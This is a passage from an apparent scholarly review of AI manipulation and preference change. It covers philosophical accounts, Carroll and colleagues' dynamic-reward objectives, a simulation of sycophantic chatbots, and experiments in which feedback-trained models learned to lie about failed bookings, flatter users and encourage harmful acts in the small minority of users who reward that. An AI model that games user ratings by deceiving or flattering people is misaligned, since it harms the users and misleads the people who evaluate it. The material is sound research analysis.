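
John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) gave an influential account of reasons-responsiveness. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) summarises it as the view that people act autonomously when they grasp the objectively relevant reasons for acting one way or another, and so have a form of control over what they do. To do this, they presumably have to keep track of their situation and estimate the benefits and drawbacks of several options.

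In other theories, people need only act on motives they recognise as their own to be autonomous. Harry Frankfurt's version (1971) depends on their desires, however irrational those may seem to anyone else. By that standard, an addict who is content to be guided by a craving could count as autonomous, and so could the user of the outrage feed once they had embraced their new taste.

That user has a goal. If the feed moved the angry items to another tab, the user would open that tab, which is the kind of adaptation that *Discovering Agents* tests for. But the same user might keep clicking after learning that the headlines misquote people. Some users would not see why a misquotation matters, while others would see it, resolve to stop and then open the next item anyway. Both pursue a goal without responding to the reasons against it.

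Bonicalzi and colleagues warn against idealising people's ability to respond to reasons. Psychological research suggests that surroundings and automatic processes drive much apparently rational behaviour, so no self is free of outside influence. Theories that examine where a motive came from also have no easy, non-arbitrary way to separate causes that undermine autonomy from ordinary influences.

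Bonicalzi and colleagues also distinguish the ability to act autonomously from the right to be treated as someone who has that ability. A company that builds a website to mislead people violates that right even if experienced users are not fooled, and a person who falls for fake news still has it. A user's lapses therefore do not give a platform the right to manage that user through its feed.

### Rival accounts of manipulation

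If influence through reasons is acceptable, manipulation should be influence that relates to reasons in some faulty way. Philosophers disagree about what the fault is, and their accounts differ on whether a feed that maximises clicks without intending anything is manipulative.

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The usual example is a subliminal "Drink Coke" message that makes people buy the drink without deliberating, although such messages almost certainly do not work this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that very few influences would meet this standard. Guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration would not count, because their targets still deliberate. The outrage feed mostly would not count either, since the user reads each headline and decides whether to click. Only the taste for outrage grows without deliberation, and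 many harmless tastes grow the same way.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, emphasise secrecy. They define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. A betting site would fit this definition if it worked out which customers gamble when they are lonely and secretly timed its offers for those moments. The outrage feed's influence is also hidden, because the user cannot easily tell that the feed keeps showing unpopular items for the sake of later clicks. But if neither the company nor the program has identified a weakness, it is less clear that anyone is targeting one.

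In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk doubts that influence can be manipulative in this covert sense unless somebody hides it on purpose, and then rejects the requirement of secrecy altogether. In one counterexample, a father who thinks New York is too dangerous tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, an employee tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to drink, so that the colleague will miss a promotion. The influence is visible in both cases. Similarly, if a company published a notice explaining how its feed creates tastes, the influence would no longer be covert, but the feed could work as before.

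On Klenk's own account, manipulators are indifferent to whether their means of influence reveal reasons to the other person. Someone who shares fake news to show which group they belong to may not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but they do not choose the story for its truth either. Klenk first called this "carelessness", but dropped the word in *Rethinking Manipulation* because it suggested someone lazy rather than a careful schemer.

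By this standard, the click-maximising feed manipulates. If a misquotation replaces an accurate headline and the click probabilities stay the same, the best policy stays the same too. The feed can manipulate without intending anything. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, Klenk concentrates on influence that is not accidental, and the feed's influence is not accidental because training favoured whatever earned clicks.

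The drawback of this account is its breadth. A short-sighted feed that shows ten cooking items also chooses them for clicks, so it would count as manipulative even though it doesn't change the user's tastes. Klenk's standard identifies a fault in how a feed selects items, but another standard is needed to determine which feeds do serious harm.

Two other philosophers also define manipulation by its relation to reasons, but they require intention. Moti Gorin defines it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and Massimo Renzo defines it as intentional interference with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. On these accounts, a company could manipulate people through a feed, but a program without intentions could not manipulate anyone by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that all accounts based on reasons must specify which reasons count, since what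 is prudent for someone can differ from what is moral or from what they currently believe they have reason to do.

### When a change in values is legitimate

People can acquire new values without being manipulated. Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that keeps its model of a person's preferences fixed avoids causing illegitimate changes but may prevent legitimate ones.

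Ammann judges whether a change in someone's values is legitimate by the process that produced it, whatever values result. In one of Ammann's examples, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, listens closely for several weeks and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she has joined a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to instil this love. Daniel chose the process and could have stopped at any point, whereas the cult undermined Elsa's ability to stop. Finley's case is harder to classify. A recommender shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, and compulsive viewing can weaken a person's ability to change course.

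This gives us a distinction that click probabilities don't. A user who asks for lessons on knife skills and can end them at any time is directing the change, while one who drifts into outrage is closer to Finley's position.

The standard would also exclude some changes that people might welcome. Someone may sensibly commit to a change that they cannot interrupt, since stopping halfway can be more dangerous than finishing. Ammann acknowledges that a button which instantly turned everyone against war would fail the standard, and accepts this loss in order to avoid much worse outcomes.

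### Advising someone whether to quit a job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply similar ideas to AI assistants. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that a ranking of two options leaves out why someone prefers one of them. They also argue that people who rate chatbot replies for training are usually judging how well a reply meets a standard such as helpfulness, and that their ratings do not reveal what the eventual user wants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this criticism and adds that the ratings record judgments from one point in time, while users and the world keep changing.

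Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure but dull job and train as a nurse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model such a decision in three stages: the person evaluates each option by each value, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides. Say that the user gives staying 8 points for security and 3 for interest, and gives training 4 for security and 8 for interest. If security has weight *w* and interest has weight 1 − *w*, staying is better when

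8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) > 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*),

which means that *w* is greater than 5/9. A system designed to satisfy preferences would estimate *w* and recommend the option with the higher total. But the user may not have a definite *w*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that some values resist comparison, so that neither option is better and yet the two are not equally good. A system that supplies its own weight has then made the decision for the user.

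A system rewarded for approval could work out which way the user was leaning and offer arguments for that choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead meet a standard of good assistance, which society would have to agree on. They suggest that a good assistant does not assume it knows a person's values, helps them make an informed choice, and stays neutral when the options are not comparable.

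In the conversation about the job, the system would therefore ask what the user values about work and how long their savings would last. It would explain what the training costs and whether the user could return to their old job, including facts the user might not want to hear. It could point out that the answer depends on how much security matters to them, without pretending there is a right amount. It would raise the same considerations with someone in the same position who was inclined to stay.

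The user might finish this conversation undecided and rate it poorly. They might also realize a month later that they care more about security than they had thought. A good assistant would help them act on that realization, even if it contradicted everything the assistant had inferred about them.

A system can follow such standards within each conversation and still have an incentive to influence the user across conversations. If it is rewarded for how well it carries out each request, and training maximises the total reward over many requests, it gains by persuading people to make easier ones. It might steer the user towards asking for a resignation letter, which is easier to write well than advice about a hard choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing systems with no preference between one sequence of requests and another. Such a system would try to do each task well but have no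 reason to influence which tasks it received. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

### True statements that mislead

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how chatbots that flatter their users could lead some of them into delusions. It uses a simulated user who makes no errors of reasoning to test the assumption that a system respects people's judgement as long as it tells the truth and lets them draw their own conclusions.

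The user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts with 50% confidence in the claim, which is in fact true. In each round, the user says that the claim is true or that it is false, choosing each answer with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 0.6, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion they just voiced. The user then updates their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

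Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always in steps of 10 percentage points. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level and counted those in which the user ever became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of conversations with one that was always sycophantic and could invent evidence, because the user became certain of whichever view the chatbot had begun to reinforce.

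They then tried two remedies: restricting the chatbot to true reports, and warning the user. A warned user knew how a sycophantic chatbot selects its reports and tried to infer from the conversation how often it was doing so. Both remedies reduced the harm, but neither eliminated it:

| What the chatbot can report | User | Levels of sycophancy that significantly increased false certainty |
|---|---|---|
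| True or invented evidence | Not warned | 10% and above |
| Only true evidence | Not warned | 10% and above |
| True or invented evidence | Warned | 10% to 50% |
| Only true evidence | Warned | 20% and above |

A short calculation shows how true reports can mislead an unwarned user. Each misleading report multiplies the user's odds on the falsehood by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each accurate report divides them by 1.5. Twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones are enough to exceed 99% confidence. An impartial chatbot gives a misleading report 40% of the time. If the user has just voiced the false view, a truthful sycophant can give one whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence is misleading, which has probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the user has voiced the true view, it gives one only when both are misleading, which has probability 0.4² = 0.16. For a user whose confidence in the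 falsehood is *p*, the chance of a misleading report is therefore

0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*).

This exceeds one half once *p* is above about 0.71, which the user reaches after three more misleading reports than accurate ones. From then on, true evidence is more likely than not to take them further from the truth. The chatbot only supports what the user has just said, so it is not trying to convince them of anything.

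Users who had been warned could detect a chatbot that constantly invented agreeable evidence, and they learned to discount what it said. A chatbot that selectively told the truth misled them more often, probably because this leaves fewer statistical traces. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics showing that a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even when the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

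The simulation does not show how often this happens to real people. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models were sycophantic in 50% to 70% of cases, but the simulation's parameters were plausible rather than measured. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which real users had developed delusions. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. Because these logs come from cases that went badly, they can't be used to estimate how common such flattery is in general. Agreement in these conversations seems to have been more emotional than in the simulation, where it took the form of selected evidence.

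A defender of the reasons-based view can reply that the sycophantic chatbot never respected the user's judgement, because it chose facts to please the user. By Klenk's standard, it manipulates even when every statement is true. This reply seems right, but it makes the standard harder to apply, because a user who can check that each statement is true still cannot easily tell what the chatbot left out.

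Real people also have defences that the simulated user lacks. They can ask for the best evidence against their view or consult someone else, and a system could encourage them to do both. Suspecting a chatbot of flattery may not be enough alone to protect them. Chandra and colleagues describe two men whose delusions continued to develop after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

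### Emotion, habit and requested steering

People often choose well without weighing arguments. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body can move someone who already knows the facts, and they are not obviously manipulative. One reply is that emotions can also be responses to reasons. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Fear of lung disease suits the facts about smoking. Anger at an injustice reported in a headline suits the facts only if the injustice happened. A feed that applied this standard would have to assess what its items claim, which click probabilities do not show.

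Habits save people the effort of planning every action, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a sensible use of limited thought. A habit can serve someone's values even if they no longer think about why they have it. They are still responsive to reasons if they would revise the habit on learning that it had stopped serving them. The reader who still clicks on stories about a school dispute after it has ended has not revised the habit.

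Some influence on choices is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and patients are more likely to accept one described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate, although these mean the same thing. Every feed has to show something first. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, sometimes conclude that deliberately choosing the more persuasive presentation is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded train who cannot avoid bumping into people but is still not entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door.

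People also ask to be steered. A student might tell a chatbot on Sunday to nag them every evening until they have revised for an exam. Nagging is a common form of manipulation, but by Ammann's standard it is legitimate here, because the student chose it for a good reason and can call it off. Suppose the student tells the chatbot on Thursday to stop. They may have realised that they need sleep more than revision, or this may be the lapse they foresaw on Sunday. If they had reasons on both days, respecting those reasons does not by itself determine which instruction the chatbot should follow.

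## The case that no model settles whose preferences count

The student who asks the chatbot for nagging on Sunday and for silence on Thursday gives it two conflicting instructions. A better model of the student would describe the conflict more accurately but wouldn't resolve it. Carroll and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that this problem arises whenever a system can change what people want. In their first example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If its training rewards Alice's future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging healthy habits. Alice would then be satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

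### Decision processes with changing rewards

An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward version with a family of reward functions, one for each mental state the person can be in. They write the mental state as θ and include in it anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function now covers the next mental state as well as the next state of the world:

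*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*).

The reward function *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) gives the value a person in mental state θ places on a step in which action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′. The person does not have to be in state θ when the step happens, so someone can object today to a future in which a system manipulates them and they enjoy it.

A policy is optimal for θ if it earns the highest expected total when *R*θ scores every step. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every mental state the person could reach. The feed example is ambiguous if click probabilities measure how much the user values each item, because ten cooking items are best by the user's original tastes and ten outrage items are best by the tastes the user acquires.

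In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Natural Bob scores exposure at −100, and would not want it even if he became a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob scores it at 100, and would want it to continue even if he stopped believing. Suppose we score each step by Bob's preferences at that time. The first exposure then scores −100 and each later one scores 100, for a total of 0 after two steps and 100 after three. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to expose Bob every time, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss, as in the horizon theorem.

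### Why adding the mental state does not identify the judge

A designer would not remove the ambiguity by making Bob's mental state part of the state of the world and using one reward function, *R*(*s*, θ, *a*, *s*′, θ′). Bob begins the first exposure in one mental state, θ, and ends it in another, θ′. The formula includes both, but Bob values the step at −100 in one and 100 in the other.

The most natural reading uses θ, the mental state at the start of the step. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is a choice, because it ignores θ′ and every other state in which Bob might have an opinion. They also prove that a single reward function in an ordinary decision process can represent whatever way a designer chooses to score whole histories, as long as the process's state records the history. The mathematics can therefore express any choice of whose evaluation counts, but the designer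 has to make that choice.

Carroll and colleagues question whether each person has one true reward function behind their changing evaluations. To find such a function, a system would have to correct for every bias in the person's feedback, or the person would have to give feedback in an ideal frame of mind, fully informed, impartial and calm. They doubt that either is achievable.

### Eight objectives

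They compare eight ways of choosing the judge. The last column of this table shows how each one applies to the feed example, assuming that the user starts with the original tastes and that "doing nothing" means showing only cooking.

| Objective | Motive | Failure | Feed shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time: the person's state at each step judges that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards turning people into more generous judges | Outrage |
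| Final: the state at the end judges every step | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections | Outrage |
| Initial: the state at the start judges every step | Ignoring later preferences should remove the reason to change them | Entrenches early views, and can still change the person | Cooking |
| Natural-shift: the states the person would have had without the system judge | People develop anyway, and the system should allow for it | Gives up on helping people do better than that, and can still change them | Cooking |
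| Constrained real-time: as real-time, but the person must develop as they would without the system | Rules out influence completely | Often leaves inaction as the only option | Cooking |
| Myopic: the present state judges the next step only | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to exploit it | Allows influence that pays at once, and weakens the system | Cooking |
| Privileged: one state, picked by the designer, judges every step | Some states of mind are better judges than others | The designer has to say which | Depends on the state picked |
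| Pareto rule: every possible state must find the policy at least as good as inaction | No earlier or later self should lose out | Often leaves inaction as the only option | Cooking |

Much of the disagreement comes down to which tastes score the session:

| Tastes that score each item | Ten cooking items | Ten outrage items |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the start | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.0 | 6.9 |
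| The user's tastes at the end of that session | 5.0 | 9.0 |

Scoring by the user's final tastes favours influence most strongly. The user who has come to like outrage gives full credit even to the first three items, which the original user mostly ignored. Changing the user is therefore the better choice with a horizon of only three items (2.7 against 1.5), but it takes a horizon of six if each item is scored by the user's tastes at the time. In Bob's case, final scoring makes exposure the best choice even with a horizon of one step.

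Common training methods already build in this choice, usually implicitly. Carroll and colleagues liken recommenders that maximise total clicks to the real-time objective, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. For a chatbot, the objective can depend on when the user gives ratings. If the user rates every reply and training maximises the sum over a conversation, the objective resembles real-time reward. If the user rates the whole conversation at the end, it resembles final reward. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that the system can infer the rater's mental state from the context. Without them, the learned reward mixes the views of different people at different times in arbitrary proportions, which is unlikely to be the right compromise.

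Initial reward resembles a common two-stage method, in which developers first learn what a person wants and then train a system to pursue it over many steps. A therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought would go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to win him back if he loses interest. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he will give the same answer if he is still a conspiracy theorist.

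### The reluctant poet

A system that ignores later preferences can still have a reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10.

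The best policy by Derek's initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep him one. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences, so it has no control incentive over them. But it can't give him the life he wanted without causing that change, so it does have an influence incentive. The same policy is best under the natural-shift objective, because Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone. Under final reward, the assistant keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of his years as a poet.

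Real-time reward leaves Derek alone, which Carroll and colleagues consider the acceptable outcome. In Bob's case they favor initial reward, which protects him, over real-time reward, which makes him a conspiracy theorist. One could defend initial reward in Derek's case by saying that he knew the downsides of his ambition and accepted them. They answer that a system should not keep someone permanently unhappy for a goal that person no longer has.

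### Adding up the scores of different selves

A defender of real-time reward can also reply that if the numbers in Bob's example are right, influencing him is best, because he suffers one bad step and gains many good ones. This reply assumes that −100 from natural Bob and 100 from influenced Bob measure the same thing, and that a person's good is the sum of how good each moment is for them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The feed's total of 6.9 relies on them too, since it adds clicks from the original user to clicks from the changed one.

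If natural Bob objects strongly enough, he could try to prevent the outcome by scoring exposure at −100 times the number of steps. But influenced Bob could raise his scores in response, and natural Bob could lower his again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and note that the exchange has no end.

Maximizing real-time reward can even lead a system to act against a preference that a person's selves share. In another of the paper's examples, a person in state A values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while in state B the same person values inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves therefore prefer inaction at every step. Influence leads to state B and inaction leads to state A. Over three steps starting from A, constant inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system influences the person because they value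 both actions more in state B.

### The Pareto rule and its baseline

The Pareto rule avoids such comparisons. It allows a policy π only if

*EU*θ(π) ≥ *EU*θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where *EU*θ is the expected total as scored by θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it could not improve for any self without making things worse for another. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each possible future Taylor prefers their own career, but all of them agree that remaining stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career, and the rule does not say which.

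With Bob, the only policy that passes is inaction. In the feed, the result depends entirely on what counts as inaction. If it means ten cooking items, then each outrage item costs 0.3 by the original tastes, so only ten cooking items pass. Suppose instead that the feed would otherwise choose by coin toss, and so show five items of each kind on average. That feed scores 3.5 by the original tastes and 7.0 by the acquired ones. A feed with an average of *k* outrage items passes only if

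5 − 0.3*k* ≥ 3.5 and 5 + 0.4*k* ≥ 7.0.

The first condition requires *k* to be at most 5 and the second requires it to be at least 5. The two selves want opposite things, so the rule preserves whichever feed the designer treated as the starting point. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

### Two stories with the same numbers

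Most readers will side with natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues then describe a second case with the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana does not want nudges, while energised Diana wants them even for the times when she is tired. Many people would side with energised Diana, although nudging her against her present wishes may be paternalistic. But no rule based only on the numbers can side with both natural Bob and energised Diana, because the numbers are the same in both cases.

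This argument is stronger than the comparison of the eight objectives, because someone might still think of a better ninth. But it depends on the model leaving out details that could matter. Bob acquires false beliefs and Diana does not, and a model that recorded this could treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but they expect that designers in practice will not be able to elicit and represent everything that matters morally. They also assume that the system knows every reward function and how each one changes. Since the ambiguity remains even with this knowledge, they conclude that it does not come from uncertainty about people.

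They are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wishes change without a theory of whose wishes count, mostly in ways that others find acceptable. AI assistants might manage the same without being optimal by any definition.

### Governing change instead of avoiding it

Kanwal and Tran accept most of this analysis but object to its conclusion. They consider influence on preferences natural and unavoidable, and think following the Pareto rule would often mean doing nothing. They see the task as governing how people's preferences develop. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and as partly created by interaction with tools and other people.

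Their system maximises an estimate of the person's true well-being, subject to five constraints. They call these "meta-preferences", but unlike the meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin discuss, they are general standards for which changes a system may cause:

- **Inner coherence** limits the total conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as working longer hours to support a family and so neglecting it.
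- **Reflective endorsement** limits how much the person, looking back from the end, would prefer that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence** limits how far and how fast preferences may depart from a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity** requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences do not grow, on average.
- **Empowerment** requires that the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it keeps that person's options open.

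They add that systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements. A system whose effects are small and brief may need no such model of the person.

Several of these standards run into the ambiguity they were meant to resolve. Reflective endorsement relies on the preferences the user has at the end. A user who has seen ten outrage items would not want to replace any of them, and the same is true of a user who has seen ten cooking items, so both sessions pass. Derek's case does fail the standard, since the unhappy poet wishes he had never started.

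Aiming for inner coherence can lead an assistant to the wrong remedy. Alice feels torn between fast food and her health. Her assistant could reduce the conflict either by helping her eat better or by persuading her to stop worrying. Kanwal and Tran intend lower-level goals to change to fit deeper commitments, but their suggested measures of disagreement show only how far apart the layers are.

Under bounded influence, what the system may show people depends mostly on the baseline. If the baseline is a session of cooking items, a limit that blocks the outrage items also blocks the lessons on knife skills. The lessons pass if the baseline is a human tutor, but only because the designer has already decided that tutors change people for the better.

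Epistemic integrity and empowerment do better because they draw on facts that Bob's and Diana's scores leave out. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while nudges to exercise need not affect Diana's beliefs. A feed of misquotations would also fail the test of epistemic integrity because it would make the user's beliefs less accurate. That test does not rule out the taste for outrage if the headlines are accurate, and it deliberately excludes moral disagreements. Empowerment gives a system some reason to avoid creating a permanent taste when it is unsure what the user wants, whereas learning to cook adds to what the user can do. But Kanwal and Tran give no formula for empowerment, and it is little help to someone like Taylor, who has to give up one option to gain another.

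They concede that their five standards are not uniquely correct, and that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. Even their objective, true well-being, is what the earlier table calls a privileged reward. They do offer a way to state the decision openly, as a limit or a baseline that other people can inspect and dispute.

Ashton and Franklin propose asking people what they wish they wanted, and the answers can settle some cases. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their formalism to let reward functions score a move from one mental state to another. This would help with a user who has acquired the taste for outrage and still wishes they had not, because the user's earlier and later selves agree about which one to be. It would not help with Bob if natural Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist and influenced Bob is glad he became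 one.

### Weighing selves and looking for causes

Another response is to give every self a share of the decision. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* draws on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argued in 2019 that a rational choice should weigh the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. An assistant that learns only from past behaviour gives future selves no weight. In the feed, suppose that the original tastes have weight *w* and the final tastes have weight 1 − *w*. Ten outrage items then score

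2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*,

against 5 for cooking. Outrage wins whenever *w* is below 4/7, so equal weights favour it by 5.5 to 5.0. Weighing the selves replaces the question of who should judge with the question of how much each judge should count, and it again assumes that their scores are comparable.

The same paper models what happens when assistants hold people to their past values while social conditions change. Each user learns from the new conditions at rate *w*ₗ. The assistant pulls the user towards its picture of their values with strength α, and updates that picture at rate λ. If conditions change at a steady speed *v* and users do not influence one another, the model's equations imply that users trail behind by

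(*v* / *w*ₗ)(1 + α/λ).

With α = 0.8 and λ = 0.2, for example, users trail five times as far behind as they would without an assistant. The researchers propose that the assistant should pull less strongly when a user is far from the values that suit current conditions. This requires identifying those values. The researchers acknowledge that they model every change in conditions as one that people should follow, and that keeping older values could protect people if, for example, society began to abandon human rights.

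*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) observes that people often compromise their values briefly and then return to them. For example, an employee who values honesty may withhold information from a client during a negotiation because a manager asks. This suggests judging which preferences count by what people go back to when the system isn't influencing them. Bob goes back to disliking conspiracy theories, so that dislike would count, as most readers would hope. But tired Diana's preference for the couch would also count, because she goes back to it, and so would the taste for outrage in the feed, because it never fades.

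*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which period's answers an AI system should follow when someone's moral judgements change, and concludes that it depends on why they changed. Later answers should ideally count if they express better-formed preferences. If the person was paying less attention to the information provided, the system might do better to keep to the answers they gave after considering all of it. Two people could therefore change their answers in the same way but need opposite treatment, and a record of the answers alone would not show which treatment each person needed.

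## Whether dialogue systems learn to manipulate the users who rate them

The cases of Bob, Derek and the outrage feed all assume that a system trained on people's reactions will learn to shape those reactions. For chatbots, the most direct evidence comes from experiments that train language models on ratings from simulated users. The results need careful reading because a chatbot can earn better ratings without changing anyone. It can tell people what they already want to hear, just as a feed can find users who already enjoy outrage instead of teaching them to enjoy it.

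### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already received safety training. In each round it replied to simulated users, and a second language model took the user's part and scored the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers used the top-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, trained the model on both, and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising. The conversations covered four settings:

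| Setting | Length | What raises the user's rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 turn | Support for a harmful wish, such as to gamble or steal | To encourage the wish |
| Booking help | 2 turns | Not hearing that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 turns | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
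| Political questions | 1 turn | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model rarely caused problems outside the advice setting, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. In one reply, the model praised a pharmacist's plan to pay for gambling by selling medicine from work, and explained how to do it without anyone noticing. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, developed the same behaviour.

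Some of this behavior caters to users without influencing them. In the therapy and political settings, the exchange ends after one reply, and the model can raise its score just by endorsing a wish or opinion the user already has. Catering can still do harm, and over a longer conversation it can also change people, as it did Chandra and colleagues' simulated users when a chatbot kept supporting whatever they had just said.

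In the booking setting, the user can't see the tool's error message, so the rating depends on what the user believes about the booking. The model therefore has an incentive to control that belief. It can also get a better rating by changing what the user wants, for example by asking whether they are sure about visiting New York in such weather.

The advice setting comes closest to user tampering. The model's first reply affects what the user does, and the reward comes in the next turn. But the researchers built in this reward by having users enjoy the risky action and then rate later replies more highly, a setup they concede is unrealistic. As with Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed, the result shows that a model can learn such a route to reward if one exists, but not how often one exists.

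Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as to someone's values. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and the models did not become clearly more harmful than with one or two steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about the slow influence that a long planning horizon might encourage.

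No real users took part, because repeatedly deploying such models would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The closest human evidence the researchers cite is a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training models on human evaluators' approval led the models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. Users' own messages usually give a model much more information about what will please them than it has about such evaluators.

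### Targeting a small minority

Many people who discuss their problems with a chatbot would rate an uncomfortable truth higher than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, as few as 2% of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. The model could read a short description of each user, which suggested that the person was either independent or easily convinced by a chatbot. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the exploitable 2% and to answer almost everyone else appropriately.

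Even a small group of exploitable users can matter in training. Suppose that 2% of users are exploitable and rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 7. If the system gives everyone honest advice, its average rating is 6.96. If it encourages the exploitable users and gives everyone else honest advice, the average is 7.04, a difference that a company tracking average ratings would hardly notice. But if the company trains on the best-rated 6.25% of conversations, the exploitable users can supply almost a third of its positive training examples.

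The model also learned to target exploitable users when the descriptions said nothing about character. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of exploitable and other users, the descriptions differed only in the user's favourite colour, red or blue. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the descriptions mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

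In another test, the two groups had identical opening messages and no distinguishing description, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded during a longer conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others. With the invented ratings above, encouragement has the higher expected rating once the probability *p* that a user is exploitable satisfies

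9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 5*p* + 7(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* is above 5/9. A system that acts on this rule will sometimes encourage people who wanted honest advice, because it doesn't need to be certain.

### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training did not help much, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. They gave the model a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and in one version they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

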